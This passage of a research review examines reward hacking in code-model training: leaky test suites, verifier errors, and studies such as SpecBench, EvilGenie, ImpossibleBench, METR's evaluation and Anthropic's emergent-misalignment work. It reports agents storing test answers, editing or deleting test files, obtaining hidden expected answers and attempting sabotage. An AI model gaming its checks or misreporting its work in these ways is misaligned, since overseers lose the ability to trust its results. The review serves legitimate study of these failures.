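| Rank correlation between leakiness before training and suspects during it | Confirmatory | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Share of suspects on leaky tasks, minus the share on the rest | Confirmatory | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points |
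| Suspects that the audit found wrong | Exploratory | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% |
| Groups with at least one pass where every pass was a suspect | Exploratory | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% |
| Hardened arm's lead on leaky held-out tasks | Exploratory | 1.6 points | −1.4 points | Positive but inconclusive |

The Llama figure for wrong programs is the least reliable of the three because it was audited least. The last row is included because an average over all the held-out tasks could hide harm to a few of them. The Qwen result suggested such harm on the 47 held-out MBPP tasks with some leakiness, but five of those tasks accounted for 60% of the gap, and the DeepSeek result was in the opposite direction. Zhang therefore treats the Qwen result as an association that the other models did not clearly confirm.

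In about one in eight groups that had any pass, every passing program was a suspect, so suspects received all of the positive advantage. These misdirected updates had surprisingly little effect on the held-out tasks, given how many there were.

### Mistakes the models made before training

Zhang's explanation is that training selected mistakes the models already made and taught them no new ones. The evidence is mostly exploratory. If a model were learning to exploit weak tests, the share of suspects among its rewarded programs should grow during training. In the Qwen and Llama runs, the share was at its long-run level within the first steps and stayed there, and in the DeepSeek runs it fell.

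In a more direct test, Zhang picked 11 cases in which a particular wrong output kept earning rewards throughout training and asked the untrained models to write new programs for the same tasks. In 9 of the 11 cases, the wrong output was at least as common among the new programs that passed the original tests but failed the added ones as it was after training. Among all the new programs, it was less common than in the trained models' programs in every case, so the weak tests had selected these programs from a wider mix.

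The wrong programs also looked like honest attempts. In the most persistent case, the audit found 55 wrong programs, all different from one another, and a search of the suspect programs from all three models found no signs of deliberate cheating. Zhang checked whether training had made the suspect programs more probable than correct programs of similar length, and found no difference large enough for the method to detect in the DeepSeek and Llama models.

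On the leakiest tasks, where every passing program from the untrained model failed the added tests, training rarely had a better program to reinforce. Of the training groups for these tasks that had both passing and failing programs, only 14.9% contained a program that passed both the original and the added tests. On tasks with no measured leakiness, the figure was 98.8%.

Four hundred steps might have been too few for exploitation to develop, so Zhang preregistered a longer test. Runs of 800 steps, with three seeds per arm for DeepSeek and Llama, met none of the criteria for growth. The DeepSeek result is fairly strong, because the test had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. But the Llama test had a 63% chance of missing a rise of about four points over the whole run.

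These results cover models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters writing short functions, and the longer runs used the same 250 tasks. A larger model may find mistakes that a small one never makes, and a longer task, such as a change to a whole software project, gives a model more ways to pass the tests without solving the problem.

Zhang, the paper's only author, used language models to write and run the code, draft the text and review the claims. Zhang made the final decisions on the design and on individual tasks, and had the main figures recomputed from the raw logs before using them. Zhang has published the code and data, so another team could repeat the analysis. That would be worthwhile because so many of the judgements involved similar tools.

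### Why random errors average out

Other researchers have studied faulty rewards by adding errors at random. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP with the pass-rate reward. In their main experiment, each time a task came up, a random draw decided whether to reverse every test result for the whole group of programs. At the error rates they tried up to 20%, the average score on 90 validation problems late in training stayed within one point of the 0.890 reached without errors. It was two points lower at 30% and dropped substantially at 40%. The uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval at the 20% error rate that runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

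A short calculation explains why the model can still learn. Reversing all the results in a group turns each reward *r* into 1 − *r*, which changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability *p*, a program with advantage *A* receives on average

(1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A.

At *p* = 0.2 this is 0.6*A*, so the average update keeps its direction but is weaker. The model trains on each task many times, and whether the update is reversed is drawn anew each time, so the correct updates outweigh the reversed ones, whereas at *p* = 0.5 they cancel.

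A test suite with a gap accepts the same wrong programs every time the model produces them. Suppose a model's wrong programs for a task come in five equally common kinds, and every right program passes. One checker makes random mistakes, accepting each wrong program with 20% probability. Another has a fixed gap, so it always accepts the fifth kind and rejects the other four. Both checkers accept 20% of the model's wrong programs on average.

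| Average reward | Random mistakes | Fixed gap |
|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong programs, first four kinds | 0.2 | 0 |
| Wrong programs, fifth kind | 0.2 | 1 |
| All wrong programs, before training | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With random mistakes, every kind of wrong program earns less reward than a right one, so training reduces them all. With the fixed gap, training removes the first four kinds faster than it would with random mistakes, but more training doesn't help remove the fifth, because it earns exactly the same reward as a right program.

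Plesner and colleagues point out that their random errors do not model persistent blind spots. They based the error-free reward on the three original MBPP tests and measured the results with tests of the same kind, so the experiment could not have shown harm from gaps in those tests.

They did try one source of errors that depend on the program. Instead of running the tests, they had another language model predict whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the best validation score was 0.871, compared with 0.900 when they ran the tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, the score peaked at 0.704 early in training, then fell while the reward from the judge kept rising. Exploitation of the smaller judge would produce this pattern, but each judge had only one run, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that the model was exploiting it.

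### When learning fails in theory

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how many errors a reward can contain before training makes a model worse. Let TPR be the chance that a right program passes and FPR the chance that a wrong one does. Their result depends on the difference,

J = TPR − FPR,

which statisticians call Youden's index. In the notation of the two error probabilities introduced earlier, J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. On average, a right program earns J more than a wrong one. GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation σ, so the average gap in advantage is J/σ. If *w* is the probability that the model writes a wrong program, its rate of change in the simplest version of their model is

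dw/dt = −η (J/σ) w² (1 − w)²,

where η is the learning rate. Everything on the right except J is positive as long as the model sometimes writes right programs and sometimes wrong ones, so the sign of J decides the direction. If J is above zero, *w* falls towards zero. If J is below zero, *w* rises towards one, and if J is exactly zero, nothing changes on average. Errors that leave J positive only slow the learning down, so that J = 0.5 needs roughly twice as many steps as J = 1. Rad and colleagues summarise this as "rate, not fate". They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python tasks with artificial errors, and accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when it was negative.

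Both checkers in the table start with J = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. With random mistakes, J stays at 0.8 and the wrong programs eventually disappear. With the fixed gap, J falls as training removes the first four kinds of wrong program. When those four kinds make up half of the remaining wrong programs, the other half pass and J is 0.5. Once they are gone, every remaining wrong program passes and J is zero, so learning stops and the fifth kind remains.

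Rad and colleagues allow error rates to change during training, in which case their equation gives the direction of change at each moment. The conclusion that wrong programs die out depends on J staying well above zero, which a fixed gap in the tests prevents. A developer who measures J before training can therefore predict that the model will improve at first, but not how far.

### Correcting for known error rates

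The simplest way to correct rewards for a checker's known error rates, described earlier, is to subtract ρ₀ and divide by 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁. Cai and colleagues found that this correction has no effect in ordinary GRPO. With ρ₀ = 0.1 and ρ₁ = 0.2, the reward for a pass changes from 1 to about 1.29, and the reward for a fail changes from 0 to about −0.14. GRPO then subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which undoes both steps and gives the same advantages as the uncorrected rewards. Cai and colleagues therefore use a fixed or slowly changing scale in place of the group's standard deviation.

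They also devised a correction that needs only ρ₁, the chance of rejecting a right answer. It multiplies the update from a passing answer by ρ₁ and the update from a failing one by ρ₁ − 1. With the same rates, these weights are 0.2 and −0.8. A right answer passes 80% of the time, so its average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. A wrong answer passes 10% of the time, so its average weight is 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore makes wrong answers less likely, while right answers contribute nothing to the update on average. This moves the model in the same direction as error-free rewards would.

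To estimate ρ₁ during training, they used a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected mathematics answers. Correcting the checker with this estimate raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 41.1% to 43.1%. Using a language model's judgments directly as the reward gave 29.6%.

Both corrections assume that the checker has one error rate for all wrong answers and another for all right ones. Cai and colleagues broke this assumption by making errors depend on the answer's format and exact text, so that the same answer always got the same verdict. Training without a correction lowered the average score from the untrained model's 20.3% to 17.6%. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%.

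That looks like evidence that corrections work for persistent errors too, but these errors were unlike a gap in a test suite. Changing one word of a wrong answer got a new verdict, so the errors still averaged out across many wordings of the same mistake. But rewriting a wrong program changes its verdict only if it changes what the program does on the tested inputs.

The fixed gap in the table is such an error, with rates ρ₀ = 0.2 and ρ₁ = 0, so the first correction turns a pass into 0.8/0.8 = 1 and a fail into −0.2/0.8 = −0.25. Averaged over the five kinds of wrong program, the corrected reward is (1 − 4 × 0.25)/5 = 0, as it should be. But the fifth kind still gets 1, the same as a right program. Any correction based only on the verdict and the overall error rates gives tied programs the same reward, because they have the same verdict. For errors of this kind, a bias remains after the correction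 in the analysis by Cai and colleagues, who recommend improving the checker as well.

### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, built systematic errors into a checker and studied how those errors affected models trained with it. The task was adding and subtracting decimal numbers, which is easy to check exactly, so they could always tell whether the reward was right. They trained a Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters and an OLMo model with seven billion for 500 steps, using a variant of GRPO. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on new problems of the same kind.

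| Fault in the checker during training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| No fault | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts wrong answers at random, half the time | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

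Random errors and rejected right answers mostly delayed learning. The models avoided the forbidden formatting and kept learning. The systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted answers within a tolerance, the share of wrong answers that it accepted rose to nearly 100% within about 50 steps. Almost every answer then earned the same reward, so learning stopped, as it does with the fixed gap once J reaches zero.

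The two trigger words had very different effects because the models used them differently. They put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise normal calculation, but they used "python" by writing code and making up its output, so training on that reward replaced working arithmetic with invented results.

This collapse goes beyond what the simple theory predicts. The checker accepted every right answer, so TPR was 1 and J could not be negative. But the theory treats each problem separately, while a real model uses the same parameters for all of them. Writing "python" earns a reward on every problem, whereas correct arithmetic needs different steps for each. An update that makes the word more common on one problem can make it more common on the rest, which probably explains how the trick displaced right answers that earned the same reward.

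To predict which errors would do this, Egashira and colleagues compared how well answers to the same problem with and without a given phrase did on the true check before training. They then did a separate training run for each of about 60 three-word phrases. Fairly common phrases that tended to appear in worse answers led to collapse. After training with one of them, "reason step by", the model repeated its instructions and got 2% of its answers correct. Phrases that tended to appear in better answers led to a plateau. A rarer phrase that tended to appear in worse answers, "let me verify", did almost no harm, because the model learned to give correct answers without using it.

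The checker's overall error rate did not reliably predict how well the trained models did. When the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer mistakes at the start of training than when it accepted them on both sides, but the trained models did worse. One model, which had already been instruction-trained, never wrote the word "python", so a fault triggered by that word had no effect on it, though the same fault ruined the other two models.

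Using a perfect checker on one training step in ten was enough to prevent most of the damage from errors that caused a plateau, but the "python" error needed it on every second step. The models usually kept the trigger but learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. For software, the equivalent would be a much stricter review of a small part of the training data, if someone can supply one.

### What would settle the disagreement

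The experiments conflict less than their main results seem to, because they involved different kinds of errors. The random errors that Plesner and colleagues studied change from one attempt to the next, so a model can't learn to cause them. The gaps in MBPP's tests are permanent, but each lets through a particular mistake on a particular task. A model that mishandles the empty string in one function gains nothing from doing the same elsewhere. Two thirds of the training tasks Zhang could compare also had no measurable leakiness. The triggers in the arithmetic experiments were permanent and worked on every problem, so the models had a single habit to learn.

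On this account, the harm depends on whether the model already makes the accepted mistake often enough for it to come up during training, and whether the same behaviour is rewarded across many tasks. This explanation fits all the results, but no experiment has varied both factors on real test suites. The arithmetic results also held for a model with 32 billion parameters, so greater size alone may not prevent the harm. Rajan's searches suggest that it could increase the harm, since a newer model found suspicious passing patches for more than twice as many tasks as an older one.

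A decisive experiment would train a strong model on realistic software tasks, with enough training to raise its ability by tens of points. It would have three arms: one with the original tests, one with carefully repaired tests, and one with the repaired tests but with wrong programs accepted at random, at the same rate as the original tests accept them. Comparing the random arm with the repaired one would show how much harm comes from the error rate itself, and comparing it with the original one would show how much comes from making the same errors every time.

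Researchers would have to score all three arms on new tasks, using checks not used in any reward, and ask people to decide the disputed cases. They would also need to track, throughout training, what share of rewarded programs are wrong. If that share stayed flat and the original arm did about as well as the repaired one, Zhang's result would extend to the models that developers use now. If the share rose while held-out results stalled, real test suites would be having the same effect as the faulty arithmetic checkers. Researchers could then see whether shared shortcuts were the cause by separating tasks that share a shortcut with many others from those that don't.

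## When a search finds the gap: test overfitting and specification gaming

Most of the wrong programs that earned rewards in Zhang's experiment contained mistakes the models already made before training. A gap in the tests matters more when a search uses those tests to select programs. The search generates candidates, tests each one and builds on those that score best. If a candidate happens to exploit the gap and scores higher, the next round starts from that candidate, even if nobody intended the search to exploit the gap.

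### From a mistake to interference

Researchers use "reward hacking" and "cheating" for several kinds of behaviour, ranging from honest mistakes to interference with the scoring. The last-digit task, with its tests for 123, 25 and 30, can illustrate each kind.

The program `n % 10`, which fails on some negative numbers, is an honest mistake because it attempts the whole task.

A program can also overfit the visible tests without storing their inputs. Suppose a coding agent starts with a program that returns the third character of the number's text. That works for 123 but crashes on 25, so the agent adds a rule that returns the second character whenever the text isn't three characters long. The program now passes all three tests, but it crashes on 7 and returns 5 for 4567. Each change was a plausible response to a failure, yet the program handles little beyond the tests.

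The lookup table goes further and special-cases the tests. It recognises their inputs, returns stored answers and has no method for anything else.

Interference changes the tests, or the process that turns their results into a score, without fixing the program's faults, so that the score no longer depends on what the program does.

All four earn a reward of 1, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

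| | What happens | Evidence that points to it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | The program attempts the whole task and mishandles some inputs | The same mistake appears in programs written without access to the tests |
| Shaped by the visible tests | The parts fit the tested cases but don't form a general solution | Earlier versions show a patch after each failed test, and the score falls sharply on new tests of the same requirements |
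| Special-casing | The program recognises test inputs and returns stored answers | The code contains those inputs or answers, and it fails when someone renames or replaces them |
| Interference | Something changes the scoring | Files outside the program have changed, and the score falls when someone reruns the program in a clean copy |

Held-out tests alone can't place a program on this scale, because a program with an ordinary mistake and a lookup table may both fail them. Someone also has to examine the code and how it was produced. The scale does not include motive, and the earliest search tools had none.

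### Repairing programs by search

Researchers first closely studied search against tests in automated program repair, where a tool takes a faulty program and a test suite and looks for a change that makes every test pass. GenProg, a well-known repair tool for C programs, imitates evolution. It finds the parts of the program that run during failing tests, then makes a population of random patches that delete code there or copy in code from elsewhere in the program. It scores each patch by the tests it passes, favours the better ones, and combines and alters them until one passes the whole suite or time runs out.

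*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) describes GenProg's attempt to repair a faulty sorting program. The score depended on whether the items in the output were in order, but not on whether they were the same items as in the input. The winning repair made the program return an empty list, which has no items out of order. GenProg found this repair by random editing, without any representation of what sorting is for.

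In 2015, two groups measured how often this happens. Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, used 998 faulty student programs from six small assignments in a first programming course. Each assignment had two test suites. The instructor wrote one from the requirements, and a tool generated most of the other to run every branch of the instructor's solution. The researchers gave GenProg tests from one suite and scored its patches on the other.

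For 466 of the 778 programs that had failed some of the instructor's tests, GenProg found at least one patch that passed the tests it was given. The median patch passed only 75.0% of the held-out tests, and the mean was 68.7%. TrpAutoRepair, a simpler tool that tries single random edits, had the same median and a mean of 72.1%. The tools produced worse patches when they had fewer tests. For programs that already passed most of their tests, the tools were about as likely to break held-out tests as to fix them.

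The students overfitted too, and neither tool overfitted significantly less than they did. The students could submit as often as they liked, and each time they learned only how many of the instructor's tests they had passed, which is the same information a pass-rate reward gives.

*An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) re-examined patches that had been published as successes on a collection of 105 defects in large C programs. The patches came from GenProg, RSRepair (earlier called TrpAutoRepair) and one other tool.

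| Tool | Patches examined | Passed their own tests | Correct | Passing patches that amount to deleting functionality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

GenProg's developers had reported repairs for 55 of the 105 defects. Its five correct patches covered two.

Most of the GenProg patches failed even their own tests, but the tool accepted them because the scoring was faulty. Many test scripts checked only that the program finished without reporting an error and ignored its output. For PHP, the patched software also ran the script that tested it, so a bad patch could accidentally interfere with its own scoring.

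Often the only test that used a feature was the one that exposed a fault in it, so deleting the feature removed the failure. In one case the fault was in a check that stopped numbers from growing too large for the memory set aside for them. The patches removed the check, which brought back a security hole that could let an attacker run their own code.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a tool that can only remove functionality, to see what GenProg's elaborate search was adding. Kali found patches that passed the tests for 27 defects and correct patches for three, compared with 18 and two for GenProg. They also fixed the scoring, added tests that exposed the wrong patches and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added a test for each of those defects, it produced none.

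Better tests ruled out the false positives but didn't help GenProg find correct patches. Another repair tool could have written correct patches for 20 of the defects, but GenProg could have done so for only three of those. A language model can write a far wider range of programs, so it is more likely to write correct ones that still earn reward under stricter tests.

Qi and colleagues also pointed out that a weak test suite may be good enough for human developers, who understand the program and want to repair it properly. The same suite can fail badly when a tool is built only to pass it. A project's past success with its tests is therefore weak evidence that they will work as a reward.

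Repair tools have improved since then. *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?* (2025) reports that repair guided by one set of tests now raises the score on held-out tests, on average across its benchmarks, though some patches still overfit and do harm. A search against three tests can overfit even a function with 256 possible inputs, where undecidability doesn't arise and a complete suite would solve the problem. *The Undecidability of Overfitting in Automated Program Repair* (2026) nevertheless argues that overfitting is a fundamental consequence of undecidability and that it is a mistake to blame weak tests.

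### Two rewards outside programming

The same thing happens with rewards unrelated to code. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind collected examples in *Specification gaming* (2020), and two have become classics.

In the boat-racing game CoastRunners, the designers wanted an agent to finish the race quickly. The reward depended on how many targets the boat hit along the course, not on its progress towards the finish. The agent learned to drive in circles, hitting the same targets repeatedly.

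In the other case, a simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one. The reward measured the height of the red block's bottom face but not what the block was resting on. The agent flipped the red block over, which raised its bottom face without stacking the blocks.

Both agents did what was rewarded, without tampering with the scoring. Their designers had chosen measures that usually go with success, since a boat that races well hits targets and a stacked block sits higher. But search found ways to score well on those measures without succeeding. The empty list is the same kind of exception, because it passes a check for order that a properly sorted list would also pass.

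### Agents that build whole systems

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) studies search against tests in much larger programs. Its 30 tasks range from a reader for a common data format (about 1,500 lines in the reference solution) to an operating-system kernel (about 110,000). An agent receives a detailed description and a visible test suite, then writes and revises its program over many steps. The visible tests cover one feature at a time, while the held-out tests combine those features in ways the description already requires. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query.

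The measure is the share of visible tests passed minus the share of held-out tests passed. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but held-out scores varied widely.

The most extreme program came from a task to write a C compiler, which translates C programs into instructions a computer can run. OpenAI's Codex agent produced a 2,900-line table that matched each visible test program to its expected output and returned that output. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

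Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. A separate search procedure called AIDE selected which version to keep by visible score. It discarded the compiler for a program that scored higher on the visible tests but couldn't compile anything new.

Zhao and colleagues found few deliberate exploits of this kind. Programs whose features worked separately but not together were much more common. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the held-out ones. It handled joining, grouping and filtering in separate pieces of code that shared no record of which columns a query was using, so a query that grouped rows by a column from a joined table failed. The agent had written code to pass each test without building the common structure these features needed.

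The gap was larger for bigger programs. Zhao and colleagues found that its 90th percentile, the level that one run in ten exceeds, rose by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution (their abstract gives 28). The largest gap was 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks above 25,000 lines. They suggest this is because the number of ways features can interact grows much faster than the number of tests of single features. Size is only a rough guide to the gap, though, with an R² of 0.21, where 1 would be a perfect fit.

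More searching did not reliably close the gap, and in several set-ups the worst cases got worse. In an earlier experiment by the same team, agents worked on speeding up small programs for graphics chips. The visible score was the program's speed on its own, and the real goal was faster training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks that improved on the visible score exceeded the share that improved on the real goal by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and by 57.8 at step 100.

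Zhao and colleagues call their measure the "reward hacking gap", but it also includes ordinary failures. They tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision and without SpecBench. It passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Nearly all of the difference arose because the compiler accepted invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The test suite used during development contained only valid programs, so it hadn't revealed this omission, which is much closer to an honest mistake than to a stored table of answers.

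Stronger models had smaller gaps, and part of the gap probably reflects how hard it is to make features work together. When the researchers added tests of combined features to the visible suite, the gap for one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap for the C compiler rose by 25 points. A program that fails every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap doesn't prove that a program is good. All four researchers work at Weco AI, and three of them helped develop AIDE, one of the search procedures they compared.

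### Lists in place of rules

A search can also take place inside a model as it reasons, and training can reward what it finds. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle gives the cars and direction of several trains and asks for a general rule that explains the directions. If train 0 has a red car and goes east while train 1 has a blue car and goes west, a good answer is "a train goes east if it has a red car".

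A simple checker applies the proposed rule to the trains in the puzzle and compares the resulting directions with the correct ones. An answer that only lists directions, such as "Train 0 goes east", also passes, although it contains no rule. Some answers disguised such a list as a rule by naming the particular cars that belonged to the eastbound trains.

To detect these lists, Helff and colleagues renamed every train and car but left the colours and other properties unchanged. A rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of names fails. The method needs only the finished answer, so it also works on commercial models whose reasoning is hidden. For code, replacing a test's inputs with equivalent ones would similarly expose some kinds of special-casing.

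They gave each model 1,000 puzzles and counted the answers that passed the simple checker but failed after the renaming.

| Model | Answers that relied on names |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, low / medium / high reasoning effort | 0 / 32 / 83 |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 13 |
| OLMo 3 32B and OLMo 3 7B | 0 |
| Eight models without RLVR training | 0 |

Most of these answers came from the harder puzzles. They also became more common as reasoning effort increased, which suggests that giving a model longer to look for a rule also gives it longer to find a way to answer without one.

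Helff and colleagues conclude that the behaviour is specific to models trained by RLVR, in which a fixed check supplies the reward. Their counts support this only in part, because two of the OLMo models were trained by RLVR and never showed the behaviour, and the researchers had to assume how OpenAI trained its models.

Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model for about 500 steps, one with the simple checker as its reward and one with a stricter checker that used the renamed puzzles. With the simple checker, the model's scores on the simple check and on the renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. Then the simple score kept rising while the renamed-puzzle score levelled off, until they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. With the stricter checker, the difference stayed close to zero. They did one run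 with each checker.

The growth contrasts with Zhang's runs, where the share of suspect programs stayed flat or fell. A likely reason is that listing the trains works on every puzzle, just as the trigger words worked on every problem in the arithmetic experiments.

### When an honest program can't pass

How often an agent exploits its tests depends heavily on whether it can pass them any other way. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) took 154 hard contest problems from LiveCodeBench and put each in a folder with most of its tests. Agents could read and edit everything in the folder. Of these problems, 145 were clear and nine were ambiguous, mostly because the tests accepted only one of several valid outputs.

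| | Codex with GPT-5 | Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear problems: stored test answers | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0% |
| Clear problems: partial method that suits the tests | 0.7% | 20.7% | 0% |
| Clear problems: altered the testing files | 0% | 0% | 0.7% |
| Ambiguous problems: stored test answers | 4 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |

The agents rarely stored answers on the clear problems. All three often did so on the ambiguous ones, though nine problems are too few for a precise rate. For some of the ambiguous problems, the tests accepted only an arbitrary output that a correct program had almost no chance of producing, so storing the answer was almost the only way to pass.

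The study also shows that programs can be hard to place on the scale. Gabor and colleagues kept up to ten tests per problem hidden, but three of Claude's partial methods passed those too, while some genuine attempts failed one because they were slow or missed an unusual case. Gemini deleted test files on 3.4% of the clear problems, which looks like interference, but its program was correct each time, and the researchers think it had learned to clean up after itself. Language models that read the problem and the finished code spotted exploits better than hidden tests did. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one program on the clear problems and missed no known case. But people had confirmed only 12 cases in total, and they did not check every program that the judges had cleared.

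Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the task description. They either changed one expected answer or added a second test that required a different result from the first. They told the models to follow the description and not to modify the tests. A program that follows the description must fail the altered tests, so every pass counts as a violation and nobody needs to judge the code. For the SWE-bench tasks, they discarded altered tests that the original solution or an empty patch could pass.

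GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one changed answer, 54% of those with contradictory tests, and 2.9% of the contest problems with one changed answer. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly passed the contradictory SWE-bench tests by editing them. OpenAI's models used more varied methods, including special-casing.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. On contest problems with contradictory tests, the loosest instruction asked the model to follow the description *and* pass all the tests. Doing both was impossible, so a model that passed was at least following half of the instruction. The strictest instruction told the model to stop and explain if it found a faulty test. GPT-5's pass rate fell from 92% under looser wording to 1% under stricter wording, but OpenAI's o3 still passed 33% of the time under the strictest instruction. The high SWE-bench rates were also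 measured under strict wording, so unclear instructions can't explain them.

Letting the models flag a faulty task for a person and stop also helped. GPT-5's rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9%, although Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. Hiding the tests brought the rate close to zero but also lowered the models' scores on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped the models from editing them, but they could still special-case them.

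These figures describe models from 2025 on tasks with no legitimate way to pass, so they are weak evidence of how often the same models exploit ordinary tests. They do show how a faulty test can reward the wrong programs. If a test wrongly rejects every correct program, only programs that get around it can earn the reward for that task.

### A measurement that depends on the verdict

Exploits can make it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR (2026) had this problem in June when it tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR counts an attempt as cheating if it improves the result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated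 with the same software. In some attempts, the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers.

| Treatment of attempts that cheated | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting the cheating attempts as failures may underrate the model, since it might have solved some of those tasks properly. Counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do. Leaving them out removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. METR doesn't consider any of the three resulting measurements robust. It also notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

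OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication because it had given METR confidential information. METR says it understood the review to be about confidentiality and did not change its conclusions because of it.

METR took some reassurance from how openly the model misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. METR could be more worried if detected cheating fell sharply in later models, since those models might just be better at avoiding detection. A developer who trains a model against an exploit detector faces the same difficulty, because the detector becomes another check with its own gaps.

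### Whether the habit spreads

A model that learns to exploit its tests might also start to behave badly elsewhere. In *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL* (November 2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about ways to exploit rewards and trained it on real coding environments where those exploits worked. The model learned to use them, and then misbehaved in situations unrelated to passing tests, including by attempting sabotage.

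The wider misbehaviour depended on how the researchers presented the exploits. When the training instructions described exploiting the reward as acceptable, the model still learned to do it, but mostly didn't misbehave in other ways. The rewarded actions were much the same in both cases, so the reward alone can't account for the difference. One explanation is that rewarding a model for something it has learned to regard as forbidden makes it more likely to do other forbidden things, and that giving it permission prevents this.

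If that is right, innocent false positives should be much less dangerous. A program that mishandles the empty string breaks no rule its writer knew about, and Zhang found no sign of deliberate cheating among the suspect programs. Rewarding such a program might reinforce the mistake without teaching the model anything about breaking rules. But thousands of rewards for careless work might also teach a general carelessness that shows up outside programming. Zhang measured only programming, and the Anthropic team studied known exploits, so neither experiment tested what a large model learns when it is rewarded for honest mistakes.

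## Stronger tests, and the opposite error of demanding too much

A developer who learns that wrong programs pass a test suite can add tests, but most new tests would also fail to separate the tied programs. Researchers look for inputs that do separate them by making small changes to a correct program, comparing programs that pass, or training one model to break another's code. Someone must then decide which output is right for each input. If the description doesn't specify the right output, the new test may reject programs that fully meet the description.

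### Small changes to a correct program

Mutation testing starts from the reference solution. A tool makes one small change to it, such as replacing a number or removing a function call, and runs the test suite on the altered program, called a mutant. If any test fails, the suite has killed the mutant. The tool repeats this with many changes, and the mutation score is the share of mutants the suite kills.

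For the last-digit task, the reference would be the correct program B, `abs(n) % 10`. The table shows four mutants, with the three original tests and what each mutant returns for −123.

| Mutant | 123 | 25 | 30 | Result | −123 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `abs(n) % 11` | 2 | 3 | 8 | Killed | 2 |
| `abs(n) // 10` | 12 | 2 | 3 | Killed | 12 |
| `n % 10` | 3 | 5 | 0 | Survives | 7 |
| `abs(-n) % 10` | 3 | 5 | 0 | Survives | 3 |

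The suite kills two of the four mutants, a score of 50%. One survivor is program A. A tester who looks for inputs where `n % 10` differs from the reference will soon try a negative number, which is the test the suite is missing. The other survivor computes the same function as the reference, so no test can kill it. No general method can recognise all such equivalent mutants, so testers often leave them in the count, and the score then understates how good the suite is.

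*CodeAssay* (Siddeeq, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) applied mutation testing to its benchmark of 185 Python tasks. The benchmark's test suites run 98.5% of the statements and 97.0% of the branches in the reference solutions, but killed only 82.6% of 4,008 mutants. The hidden tests, which alone decide a program's grade, killed 74.8%. These scores are lower bounds because they count equivalent mutants, which behave the same as the original program and so can't be killed by any test.

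A high mutation score is evidence only that a test suite catches small mistakes. With −123 added, the last-digit suite kills every mutant in the table that any test could kill, but a program that just looks up four stored answers would still pass.

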